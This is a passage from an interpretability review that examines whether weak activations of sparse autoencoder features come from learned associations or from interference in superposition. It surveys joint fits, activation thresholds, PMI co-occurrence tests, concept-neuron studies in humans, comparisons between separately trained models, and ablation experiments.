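The larger encoder reconstructed the activations better with fewer features, as we would expect if some of the standard encoder's activations were unnecessary. Sparse coding used about half as many features but had a higher error, so its result is harder to interpret. That result also depended on a cut-off, because none of the values was exactly zero and O'Neill and colleagues counted only those of at least 0.00001. An iterative method can therefore create very weak activations just by stopping early.

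Features from the larger encoder were also easier for a language model to explain, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder. The explanations came from each feature's ten strongest examples, so the higher score doesn't establish that the weak activations improved. O'Neill and colleagues recommend sampling from the whole range of activations in future.

### Does the activation survive a joint fit?

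The two-feature example suggests a test for a single weak activation. A researcher keeps the dictionary fixed, discards the encoder's values for that input, and fits the values of all the features together. If the "Golden Gate Bridge" activation drops to zero, the other features on that input were enough to explain it. O'Neill and colleagues used a fit of this kind on their artificial data, but reported only overall scores and did not check what happened to weak activations.

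The result depends on the cause in ways that are easy to get wrong:

| Why feature A is weakly active | After a joint fit |
|---|---|
| The encoder picks up B, and B is in the dictionary | Disappears |
| The encoder picks up B, and B is missing from the dictionary | Survives |
| An earlier layer added a little of A because of an association | Survives |
| An earlier layer added a little of A because of interference | Survives |
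| A is present, but a more specific entry covers it | Disappears |

The second row follows from the example. Without B in the dictionary, the best fit to $x = d_B$ activates A at 0.3 minus half the penalty. This could be common for rare concepts, since Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary has to be larger to include features for them.

A dictionary that is too small can also distort its entries. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies autoencoders with fewer entries than there are true features. Squared error favours reconstructing several features imperfectly over reconstructing one perfectly, so when two features are correlated, an entry for one includes part of the other. In the simplest case, a single entry represented a parent feature and a child that occurs only with it, and the best direction lay between the parent alone and the sum of the two. An autoencoder with enough entries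 learned the true features despite the correlation.

If the bridge entry's direction included a little of an unlisted feature for San Francisco fog, the entry would respond weakly to fog in the city even when the language model kept the two concepts perfectly separate. A joint fit with the same dictionary wouldn't remove the response, because the error is in the direction. The response would reflect a real correlation in the data, but the autoencoder, rather than the language model, would have learned it.

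The last row of the table concerns absorption, in which the pressure to use few features can stop a general feature such as "math" from firing when a more specific one such as "algebra" does (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*). Suppose the true directions for "math" and "algebra" are perpendicular, and the autoencoder's algebra entry points exactly between them. A text about algebra contains both at a value of 1. The autoencoder can describe it with the algebra entry alone, at a total activation of 1.41, or with two separate entries, at a total of 2. The pressure favors the lower total, so "math" has an activation of zero even though the text is about mathematics. A joint fit is subject to the same pressure and may therefore delete a genuine activation.

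The Arabic feature has gaps that look similar. It failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with clear labels in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. In a sample of the texts that failed to activate their feature, human raters judged 79% indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. So a zero activation in an autoencoder is weak evidence that the concept is absent, whether the encoder or a joint fit produced the zero.

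A more basic objection to the test is that the joint fit can correctly show that A is absent while the model behaves as if a little of A were present. Like the simple encoder, the model's next layer reads its input with weighted sums and a nonlinearity, so if it reads along A's direction, it also gets 0.3 from an input that contains only B. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model can't access. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to simple encoders too strict, because many rounds of computation produce a transformer's activations. That is a fair argument about which features exist in the activations, but it is less persuasive about what the next layer can read from them in one step.

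### Building the subtraction into the encoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, made the encoder work more like a joint fit by using matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches the input, records the size of the match as that feature's activation, subtracts the feature's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In the two-feature example, B matches at 1 and A at 0.3, so the algorithm picks B and subtracts it, leaving nothing for A to match.

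Matching pursuit can still make mistakes because it chooses one feature at a time. If A and B are both present at 1, each matches at 1.3. If the algorithm takes A first, it records 1.3 for A and then 0.91 for B, when both should be 1. A related algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, readjusts all the chosen values after each step and would end with the correct values.

Costa and colleagues compared their matching-pursuit autoencoder with four standard types on MNIST (handwritten digits) and some larger vision models. A one-pass encoder is guaranteed to find the right features only if no two directions overlap much. On MNIST, the matching-pursuit dictionary contained more overlapping directions than the others, but the features it used for any one image overlapped less. Among the standard types, dictionaries with more overlap also activated more overlapping features together. This fits the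 idea that one-pass encoders let similar features trigger each other, although results on digits may not carry over to language.

Their results also show that a weak activation can mean something different in an autoencoder that selects features by matching pursuit. The first features selected tended to have large activations and looked like whole digits. Later ones had smaller activations and added individual pen strokes. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, presents this as an advantage for concepts that form hierarchies, since each new feature explains what the earlier ones left out. In such an autoencoder, a small value may be a precise correction to a broad description and needn't be a sign of doubt or a loose association.

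### What a threshold removes

Most autoencoders handle weak activations more simply, by setting them to zero. A ReLU with a negative bias does this but also lowers every activation that remains. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A gated autoencoder computes whether a feature is on separately from how strongly it is on, which has much the same effect. TopK keeps the *k* largest values on each token, whatever their size.

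The table below applies these rules to feature A in the two-feature example. The first column of results shows the plain linear readout, and the joint fit assumes a negligible penalty.

| True values | Plain readout | Bias of −0.3 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | TopK, *k* = 1 | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0.3, B = 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A = 0.3, B = 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
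| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's reading is 0.3 in both of the first two rows, but it is interference in the first and a real, weak signal in the second. No threshold on that reading can remove the interference and keep the signal. JumpReLU removes both. In the third row, it lets through a reading of 0.6, half of which is interference. TopK gets the first two rows right only because *k* happens to match the number of features present. With *k* = 2, it would keep the false 0.3 in the first row.

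Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding small activations to zero barely affects the reconstruction, but the model may still need those activations. If a feature doesn't overlap with the others, removing an activation of size *a* adds about *a*² to the squared error. Removing an activation of 0.1 therefore adds a hundredth as much error as removing an activation of 1, even if the model needs the smaller one. Training that minimises squared error will tend to put little weight on preserving weak activations, whatever their source.

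Thresholds may also explain why some features failed to fire in Tian and colleagues' test, since that dictionary uses JumpReLU. A feature's output would be zero whether it responded to the new texts just below its threshold or not at all. The encoder's values before the threshold is applied would distinguish these cases and show how often a feature's below-threshold responses occur on related text.

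## Checking against training data and separately trained models

To investigate the origin of a weak activation without changing the model, researchers can check whether the two concepts occur together in the training data and whether the same weak activation appears in a separately trained model. Both should usually be true for a learned association and false for chance interference.

### Measuring association in text

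The standard measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\log(P_{ij}/P_i P_j)$, which the dot products of word embeddings reproduce. Suppose one concept appears in 1% of documents and another in 2%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.02% of documents. If they appear together in 0.1%, that is five times the rate expected by chance, and their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. A PMI of zero means the concepts appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means less often.

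The result depends on what counts as occurring together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) counts pairs of nouns that are up to 16 words apart within the same Wikipedia article. It weights each pair by 16 divided by the distance, so closer pairs count more. A narrow window like this suits a feature that responds to particular phrases, but counting over whole documents is probably better for a feature that responds to a text's topic.

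PMI is unreliable when counts are small. If two concepts each appear in ten documents out of a million and share just one, that single document makes their co-occurrence 10,000 times higher than independence predicts. Independent concepts found in 1% and 2% of documents would share two documents on average in a sample of 10,000, but there is a 14% chance that they share none, which makes their PMI minus infinity. *Linguistic Matrix Theory* (2017) notes that negative values are less reliable in practice and that researchers commonly replace them with zero.

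That loses information about concepts that avoid each other, which left some of the clearest traces in the toy models. Karkada and colleagues use a version that stays finite:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

It is close to PMI for weak associations, gives 1.33 for the pair that co-occurs five times as often as chance, and can't go below −2.

### Comparing it with weak activations

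To test a "Christmas" feature, a researcher would choose a few hundred other concepts and collect many inputs that mention each one. They would then average the feature's activation over each concept's inputs, including zeros, and check whether the average rises with the concept's PMI with Christmas. A rank correlation is enough, since there is no reason to expect the relationship to be linear. If the weak activations come from accidental overlaps, the correlation should be near zero.

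The inputs must not mention Christmas itself, because those mentions could make the feature's average activation follow PMI even if it had no weak activations. In the earlier example of concepts that appear in 1% and 2% of documents, suppose that the feature for the rarer one activates at 10 whenever its concept is present and at zero otherwise. Because 5% of the documents about the more common concept also contain the rarer one, the feature would average 0.5 on them, compared with 0.1 on documents about a concept with no association. The averages would follow PMI closely only because the feature detects its own concept.

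The same average can also come from different patterns, such as 0.1 on every input, or 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Costa and Tolooshams note that interference between two features can likewise have the same total whether the interactions are frequent and weak or rare and strong. A fixed association between the concepts should produce the steady pattern, so the spread is worth reporting too.

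Still, co-occurrence should predict averages best. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words, averaged over a whole corpus. This average correlates strongly with co-occurrence, and corpus averages predict much of how a word's mean representation changes from layer to layer, but not what the model does with the word in a particular sentence. A strong correlation with PMI would therefore explain a feature's typical response to a concept, but would not settle whether any single weak activation is a learned association or interference.

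### Associations that a reader would miss

Counting how often two concepts occur together in the training data is better than asking a person whether they seem related, because people don't know what the data contains. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on "pone", and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi". These are abbreviations for PLOS journals in citations, and they make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train the model. "Pone" very likely occurs alongside biology in this data, but a reader who knows it only as a kind of corn bread would dismiss a biology feature's faint response to it as noise.

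Direct counts can also miss associations. For example, the circle of months remained even after every co-occurrence between two months was deleted. The deletion changed only 144 of the 625 million entries in Karkada and colleagues' co-occurrence table, which covers 25,000 words. They explain that the table's main patterns come from all the seasonal words together and get stronger as the number of such words grows, so changing a fixed number of entries hardly affects them.

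Karkada and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2020) that changed the text itself. In the best-known word embedding analogy, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both words of a pair from such an analogy, for example "king" and "queen", and the embeddings still completed the analogies accurately.

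Both results make it harder to settle the origin of a weak activation by deleting co-occurrences and retraining. If the activation disappeared, the deleted text was probably its source, but if it survived, it could be either interference or an association the model learned indirectly. The dot product of two word embeddings trained on the same corpus also reflects indirect associations, so it may be a better measure for the correlation test than raw PMI.

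There is good evidence that co-occurrence and geometry are related in language models, but some of it is less independent than it looks. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped sparse autoencoder features that tend to be active together and found that, at a coarse enough scale, the groups also cluster in space far more than they would if the geometry were random. However, they measured co-occurrence between feature activations, not between concepts in the training text. If two directions overlap by accident, one feature can activate the other, so the overlap itself makes them co-occur. Counting how often the concepts appear together in the text avoids this problem.

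### The same test on human neurons

Goh and colleagues judged the Trump neuron's responses against their own sense of who is close to Trump. Neuroscientists had already made the equivalent comparison with an independent measure. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region needed for memory, respond to almost any picture of a particular person or place, and a few respond to several people or places. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) asked in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* whether the people or places that one neuron responds to are related.

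De Falco and colleagues recorded from 49 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. In each of 99 sessions, a patient saw about 100 pictures of known people and places, six times each. The recordings contained 261 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrodes could not separate) that responded to more than one picture. To measure association, they used a score based on PMI that compares the number of web pages that mention both names with the numbers that mention each. Twelve patients also rated how strongly they themselves related some of the pictures.

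Pairs of pictures that activated the same unit had significantly higher association scores than other pairs. Visual similarity, fame and broad categories did not explain the difference. Even among actors, two who activated the same neuron were more closely associated than other pairs. The same controls apply directly to artificial networks, where "shuttle" and "shuttled" can share a response because of their spelling.

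The patients' ratings separated the pairs better than the web scores did, at least for single neurons. One neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives, a connection no web search could have predicted. For a language model, the equivalent is to count co-occurrences in its own training data rather than in whatever text is easiest to get.

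A neuron that responded to one picture also responded to a second about 1% of the time when the two were weakly associated and about 4% of the time when they were strongly associated. Since neurons usually did not respond to the second picture even when the association was strong, the absence of a weak activation is poor evidence that no association exists.

Even the 1% is more than chance alone would give. *When shared concept cells support associations* cites an estimate that each concept involves about 0.23% of the neurons in this region. If each concept used a random selection of neurons, a neuron that responds to one concept would have a 0.23% chance of responding to any other particular concept. The excess may arise because some neurons respond to more things than others. De Falco and colleagues also point out that items with a weak link on the web may have a personal link for the patient.

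Their main test also excluded faint responses, counting only those in which the neuron's typical firing was at least five standard deviations above its baseline. A further analysis dropped this criterion, though it still ignored the smallest increases, and correlated each unit's activity for all pairs of pictures with the web scores. The correlation was significant for 76 of 399 units, or 19%, where chance would give about 5%. One neuron that responded to the plainly related Superman and Mr. Incredible did not pass because it responded to so little else. A language model feature with few weak activations could easily fail a similar test for the same reason.

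A shared response may also depend on what the person is doing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three also responded, after a delay, to pictures other than their preferred ones, but only when the task required a comparison with the preferred concept. De Falco and colleagues' patients had no such task, and their neurons responded so quickly that deliberate recall is an unlikely explanation. In a language model, however, a text about Mike Pence may activate a Trump feature because the sentence requires a comparison with Trump.

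### Two models that differ only in their random seed

Which features overlap by accident depends partly on chance in training, such as the random starting weights. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds should therefore learn the same associations but have different accidental overlaps.

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer language model twice in this way, fitted a dictionary to each copy, and matched each feature to the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic-script feature and its match had a correlation of 0.91.

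However, a high correlation between features from two models is very little evidence that their weak activations match. Suppose both features activate at 10 on the same 1,000 tokens out of a million, and each also activates at 0.5 on a different set of 1,000 tokens, with no overlap between the two sets. The overall correlation is still above 0.99. To compare the weak activations, a researcher has to leave out the strong ones.

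Such a comparison might find differences like the one for the Arabic feature, whose counterpart in the second model was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. Some of the first model's stray activations are therefore not an inevitable result of the training data. But they could come from differences between the two dictionaries rather than from interference in the language model. Costa and Tolooshams cite several studies in which repeated training runs produced different dictionaries. A sensible control is to train two dictionaries on the same model and measure how much the weak activations change between them.

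A feature's logit weights determine how it changes the score of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues plotted these weights for the two Arabic features against each other, with one point per token. Arabic tokens clustered at the top right, with high weights in both models. Nearly all other tokens formed a cloud in the middle with little correlation, so the overall correlation was only 0.23. They hypothesise that the cloud is "weight interference", meaning that these weights would ideally be zero but superposition prevents it.

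The "pone" features are a more extreme case. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both features strongly raise the score of the full stop that follows "pone" in a citation, but their effects on other tokens don't match.

Bricken and colleagues also suggest that the seeds may disagree because a feature's effect on tokens that are already very unlikely makes little difference to the loss. Training would then not correct those weights, whether or not the features were in superposition. So disagreement between seeds is good evidence that the data did not determine a weight, but weaker evidence that superposition did.

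A small weight can also reflect a real association. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, has real and apparently accidental weights of similar size. The token "fr" can occur in a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French, so the feature should raise the token's score only a little.

### What the toy model adds

Nobody knows for certain which weights in a real model are accidental, so Olah and colleagues repeated the comparison in a toy model with 100 independent features and 20 dimensions, where each feature should affect only itself. The result is directly relevant to weak activations because the weight from one feature to another is the same dot product that produces interference in the readout equation.

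They trained the model with two seeds and stopped early because the result looked more like a real language model. The weights between different features were independent across the two seeds, while every feature's weight on itself was clearly positive in both. With longer training, the weights that should exist agreed perfectly across seeds. The interference weights still disagreed but became more structured.

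Agreement between separately trained models is weaker evidence of a learned association when the features form a regular shape, because the same overlaps are more likely to recur by chance. In the pentagon, half the pairs of features have the positive overlap of 0.31. If a second model also forms a pentagon but places the features on it at random, a false reading of 0.31 has a 50% chance of recurring. Ruling out coincidence would take several more seeds.

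In a space with thousands of dimensions and random directions, one recurrence is much better evidence if the pair was chosen in advance. A given pair has about a 0.14% chance of an overlap more than three standard deviations above zero, and a second model has the same chance of repeating it. But 100,000 features form about five billion pairs, so a search through all of them would find roughly 9,000 that pass that threshold in both models by luck.

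The comparison can fail in other ways on a harder version of the toy model. Olah and colleagues gave it 128 features, 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of intended connections, so that real and interference weights overlapped in size. They had trouble finding settings in which the comparison was informative. In some, both seeds reached the same ideal arrangement, so even the interference weights agreed. In others, the two models learned very different weights. The settings they eventually used stopped working when they trained the models to convergence.

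Correlated data is a more general problem. If training aligns the directions of concepts that occur together, two models trained on the same data will tend to produce the same overlaps. A weak activation that recurs in both models could therefore still be interference in the sense of the readout equation. Its recurrence is evidence only that something common to both models caused it.

A pattern that appears in separately trained models may not be an association between concepts. Bricken and colleagues found separate base64 features for letters and digits, apparently because of how the model's tokenizer splits text. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. Any model with the same tokenizer could learn the same distinction, which would reflect only the tokenizer's design.

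### Pairs that recur but make no sense

Two models from different families share fewer accidental overlaps of this kind. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, small language models from EleutherAI and OpenAI. They used existing sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each to look for pairs of features with overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions.

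A pair of features qualified if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.4, their descriptions were very dissimilar (text-embedding similarity below 0.2), and a pair with similar descriptions existed in the other model. There were 459,229 such pairs. One recurring combination was locations and programming-language data types.

Overlaps of this size are too large to come from random directions, so something in the data, the models or the dictionaries must have produced them. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2-Small, the overlap between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so an overlap of 0.4 is 11 standard deviations above zero.

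It is less certain that so many pairs really recur. A dictionary of this size contains over 500 million pairs, and many of its features usually have similar descriptions, so a pair in one model has many chances to loosely match a pair in the other. It would be useful to compare the number of matches with the number that remain after shuffling the overlaps in one of the models.

Gong and colleagues then asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, whether the pairs had some less obvious connection, such as belonging to the same story or one causing the other. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of cases. Language models can find a connection between most things, so the researchers also ran a more careful test. They gave GPT-5-mini a strongly overlapping pair and a weakly overlapping pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, and asked which pair was more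 related. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the overlaps seem to follow meaning, but the effect is modest.

Gong and colleagues conclude that these structures are stable patterns rather than accidents of training. They also report that steering with the shared pairs affects larger models, but this doesn't show how the pairs arose. Recurrence across models also doesn't explain the pairs that look senseless. One such pair links Beethoven with expressions of frustration or suffering, which both language models had rated as unrelated. Gong and colleagues suggest that the two may occur together in text because of his deafness late in life.

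A co-occurrence count could check this guess, and it would take little work compared with annotating nearly half a million pairs. If the senseless pairs had high PMI, they would be associations that readers failed to notice. If their PMI were no higher than that of weakly overlapping pairs, the shared tokenization, the dictionaries or some indirect association would become more likely explanations.

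### Models of different widths

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tests whether chance interference falls with width as predicted, using four families of open language models. The fitted exponent for how loss falls with width is 0.91 ± 0.04, while the theory predicts 1. At the fitted exponent, doubling the width would reduce the width-dependent part of the loss to about 53% of its former value instead of 50%.

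The match is close, but it concerns the models' loss, not the weak activations of any feature. The toy model also gives a different exponent when some features are far rarer than others.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem that a wider model may represent more features. In a narrow toy model, only some features have noticeable directions and the rest vanish, but above a critical width every feature has a direction. A rare concept could therefore have no direction in a small model, gain one in a larger model, and only then start to cause weak activations in other features. These activations would appear even though the typical overlap between features had shrunk.

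A fair comparison of overlap between a small model and a large one needs many feature pairs, and preferably several seeds at each width. If a pair's overlap is accidental, its overlap in the larger model is a new random value, which may not be smaller. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions halves the typical chance overlap, from 0.031 to 0.016, but the overlap of a given pair could easily rise from 0.01 to 0.03.

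With enough models, a researcher could plot weak activations against PMI separately for each width. If chance interference causes the scatter around the trend, the scatter should narrow as width grows. If the trend stays equally steep, that would be strong evidence of learned associations. A flatter trend is harder to interpret, because a wider model may have enough room to store the same associations without overlapping directions.

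## Removing or changing weak activations to see whether the model uses them

To find out whether a weak activation affects anything, a researcher has to change it and run the rest of the model. Comparing the activation with the training data or with another model can't establish this, because it leaves the model as it is. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on a passage about an island. The table lists three things to try.

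| Intervention | Result to look for | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Set the bridge feature to zero, but only where it is weakly active | A change in the model's predictions or its loss | Use |
| Remove an "island" feature suspected of causing the response | A fall in the bridge feature, compared with the fall that the overlap predicts | Origin |
| Vary the bridge feature between zero and its usual maximum | A level below which the predictions do not change | Use |

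### Ablating only the weak activations

The researcher first chooses a cut-off *c*, such as 10% of the feature's highest value. Wherever feature *i* has an activation $a_i$ between zero and *c*, its contribution is subtracted from the model's activations:

$$x' = x - a_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The remaining layers then run on $x'$, and the researcher compares the new predictions with the old ones. The researcher should subtract from the model's own activations, because replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction would also remove everything the autoencoder fails to capture. That loss could easily affect the predictions more than removing one weak feature does.

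If removing or changing a weak activation changes the predictions and raises the loss, the activation was helping. If the predictions change but the loss falls, the activation was doing harm, which could be due to either interference that exceeded the next threshold or a misleading association.

Averaging the loss over all text can hide the effect of removing weak activations. If the feature is weakly active on 1% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 0.05 on those tokens, the average over all text rises by only 0.0005. Ablating one feature at a time can also miss an effect, because another feature may carry the same information and be enough on its own.

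*Neurons Speak in Ranges* compares ordinary ablation with range-limited ablation. The researchers used BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B to sort texts into categories. For each category, they selected the 30% or 50% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to it. Ordinary ablation always set these neurons to zero, while range-limited ablation set a neuron to zero only when its value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for that category. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points for two of the models on news articles (AG-News) and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia-14).

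| Model and data | Target category, whole neuron | Target category, range only | Other categories, whole neuron | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Ablating only the range damaged the target category almost as much as ablating the whole neuron, and damaged the other categories less. Values outside the range therefore mattered mainly for other categories. But in Llama the other categories still lost 48 to 66 points, so either the ranges overlap a great deal or the ablation disrupts the model more generally. Ablating the news ranges raised Llama's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 8.0, and ablating whole neurons raised it to 12.8.

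Some of this advantage is automatic, because a range-limited ablation changes fewer values on texts from other categories. A fairer control would zero the same number of values at random. The ranges also centre on each category's mean in neurons that respond strongly to it, so the experiment doesn't isolate weak activations. Applying the same method to a range just above zero could test those. The researchers report a similar advantage for ranges in sparse autoencoder features.

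The replacement value also matters. When the researchers replaced whole neurons in Llama with their mean, perplexity rose by between 7.4 and 8.8, compared with between 4.6 and 5.8 when they used zero. When they replaced only ranges of activations, the mean did less harm than zero, so a result from one kind of ablation may not hold for another.

### Small effects and self-repair in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, removed small effects from an entire layer at once. They traced each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution to CLIP's final representation through the later attention layers. For each neuron, they kept this effect on the images where it was largest and replaced it on all other images with its average over about 5,000 images.

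Replacing each neuron's effects on all images except the 100 where its effect was largest barely changed CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs. Replacing only the effects on those 100 images reduced accuracy significantly. The paper concludes that a neuron's effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images.

This is good evidence that small effects contribute little to naming objects, even collectively, but weaker evidence about weak activations. A neuron can fire strongly and still have a small effect if it fires in a corner of the image that later attention layers give little weight. Replacing an effect with its average also preserves any faint contribution that is the same for every image. Accuracy changes only when a different category gets the highest score, and ImageNet has no categories for individual politicians, so the test couldn't detect whether the Trump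 neuron's faint response helps CLIP represent Mike Pence.

Gandelsman and colleagues also found that ordinary ablation can understate what neurons do. Accuracy was 29.6% when they replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in one layer, but 52.3% when they replaced the neurons' activations and let every later layer respond. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for the missing neurons.

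An unchanged output is therefore poor evidence that an activation was noise. If later layers compensated for its removal, they behaved differently without it, so the model was using it in the sense defined earlier. Researchers can look for this self-repair by recording the next layer's activations as well as the final output.

### Removing a suspected source

Suppose the bridge feature reads 0.3 on the island passage and the island feature is active at 2. The bridge feature's readout weights $e_i$ have a dot product of 0.1 with the island feature's direction $d_j$. Interference from the island feature should then supply 0.2 of the 0.3. Subtracting the island feature and reading the bridge feature again gives

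$$e_i \cdot (x - a_j d_j) = e_i \cdot x - a_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$$

so the reading falls to 0.1, as predicted. But it could not have done anything else. The equation holds whatever *x* contains, as long as the reading stays above zero and the ReLU doesn't cut it off. Removing a source within the same layer only measures how much of the weak activation the overlap supplies. It can't refute the explanation.

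A proper test has to remove the source earlier and let the model recompute the bridge feature. A researcher could ablate "island" in an earlier layer or rewrite the passage to take place on a farm. If the bridge feature falls by 0.2, the overlap accounts for the island's influence. If it falls by 0.3, the layers in between probably also increased the bridge feature in response to the island, which is a learned association. A fall of less than 0.2 suggests that the edit introduced another source or removed something that was suppressing the bridge feature.

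Rewriting the passage changes many features, so the prediction has to include all of them:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (e_i \cdot d_j)\,\Delta a_j$$

Here $\Delta a_j$ is the change in the activation of each other feature *j*. Errors in these activations can produce false matches. Suppose the readout weights equal the feature directions, the directions of *i* and *j* have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, and only *i* is present, at a value of 1. A plain readout gives *j* a false activation of 0.3. Removing *j* as a supposed source of interference then lowers the activation of *i* to 0.91, even though none of it came from interference.

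Even if the match is accurate, the researcher still has to compare the overlap with the training data to find out why it exists, as with "December" and "Christmas".

### A weak activation can be what remains of a strong one

Sources can also cancel each other out. For example, a banana feature might respond weakly to a duck's bill because the bill's yellow curve adds 0.8 and other duck features subtract 0.7, leaving an activation of 0.1. Removing those other features would raise the activation to 0.8, so testing one source at a time could be misleading.

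In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) looked for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They multiplied each earlier activation by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would affect the later feature. They then added up the positive and negative contributions separately.

Some inhibition is needed for the computation itself. A network can compute "*a* or *b* but not both", for inputs of 0 or 1, as

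$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

When both inputs are 1, the first term contributes 2 and the second subtracts 2. The subtraction would be necessary however many neurons the network had. Other inhibition only cancels interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent numbers, which requires 12 hidden neurons if no two numbers share a neuron. With 12 neurons, unrelated inputs contributed nothing to an output. With 10, 8 or 6, they both excited and inhibited it, and the inhibition prevented false outputs.

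Both kinds of inhibition produce the same pattern of contributions, and in a real model nobody knows which are necessary. Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that interference from superposition should affect many features at once. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they selected images for 20 random neurons in each layer. The images that activated the neurons most differed almost entirely from neuron to neuron, but the images with the largest combined excitation and inhibition were increasingly shared between neurons in deeper layers.

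They had predicted this from superposition, but a cluttered image that activates many earlier features could also produce large contributions to every neuron. Repeating the comparison after adjusting for each image's overall activation would help. Comparing networks of different widths, as they did with their small models, would be more direct, though also difficult.

### Varying the activation within its natural range

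To look for a threshold, the researcher sets the feature to a series of values *t* between zero and its usual maximum, and leaves the rest of the activations alone:

$$x(t) = x + (t - a_i)\,d_i$$

If the output changes in proportion to *t*, even a weak activation has some effect. If the output doesn't change until *t* reaches 0.3, lower values have no effect, at least on that text. The threshold can depend on other activations. For example, when *a* = 0.2, a later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 0 if *b* is 0 but 0.1 if *b* is 0.9. The test therefore needs texts on which the weak activation occurs naturally, because those may contain the other clues it needs to affect the output.

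Small changes to a language model's activations often seem to have little effect on its predictions. In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim rotated activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from random vectors instead of real activations, there was no similar range over which the predictions stayed nearly constant.

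A 40-degree rotation moves an activation by 68% of its own length, but in 768 dimensions a random change of this size typically moves it by only 2.5% of its length along any one feature's direction. The plateau therefore shows that small disturbances to many features at once, much like those from chance interference, have little effect on the model's output, but not that a change of the same total size to a single feature would also have little effect.

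Heimersheim suggested that networks that compute in superposition need some form of error correction, or interference would grow from layer to layer. A commenter objected that plateaus would appear without superposition in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim accepted that other explanations were possible but still thought the results required some kind of error correction. The cause of the plateaus may not matter much for weak activations, since a mechanism that removes small disturbances would remove faint associations too.

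Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the activation at a prompt's last word, after the model's first layer, with a mixture of that activation and the one from a second prompt. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". As they gradually shifted the mixture from the first activation to the second, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed abruptly and then stayed close to the second's.

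The jump also appeared in the typical result for 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages. It was sharper in larger models and after more training, and absent in untrained models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output of a small model changed almost steadily. The researchers believe that both prompts lie in the same stable region. If so, small changes within a stable region can still have graded effects on the output.

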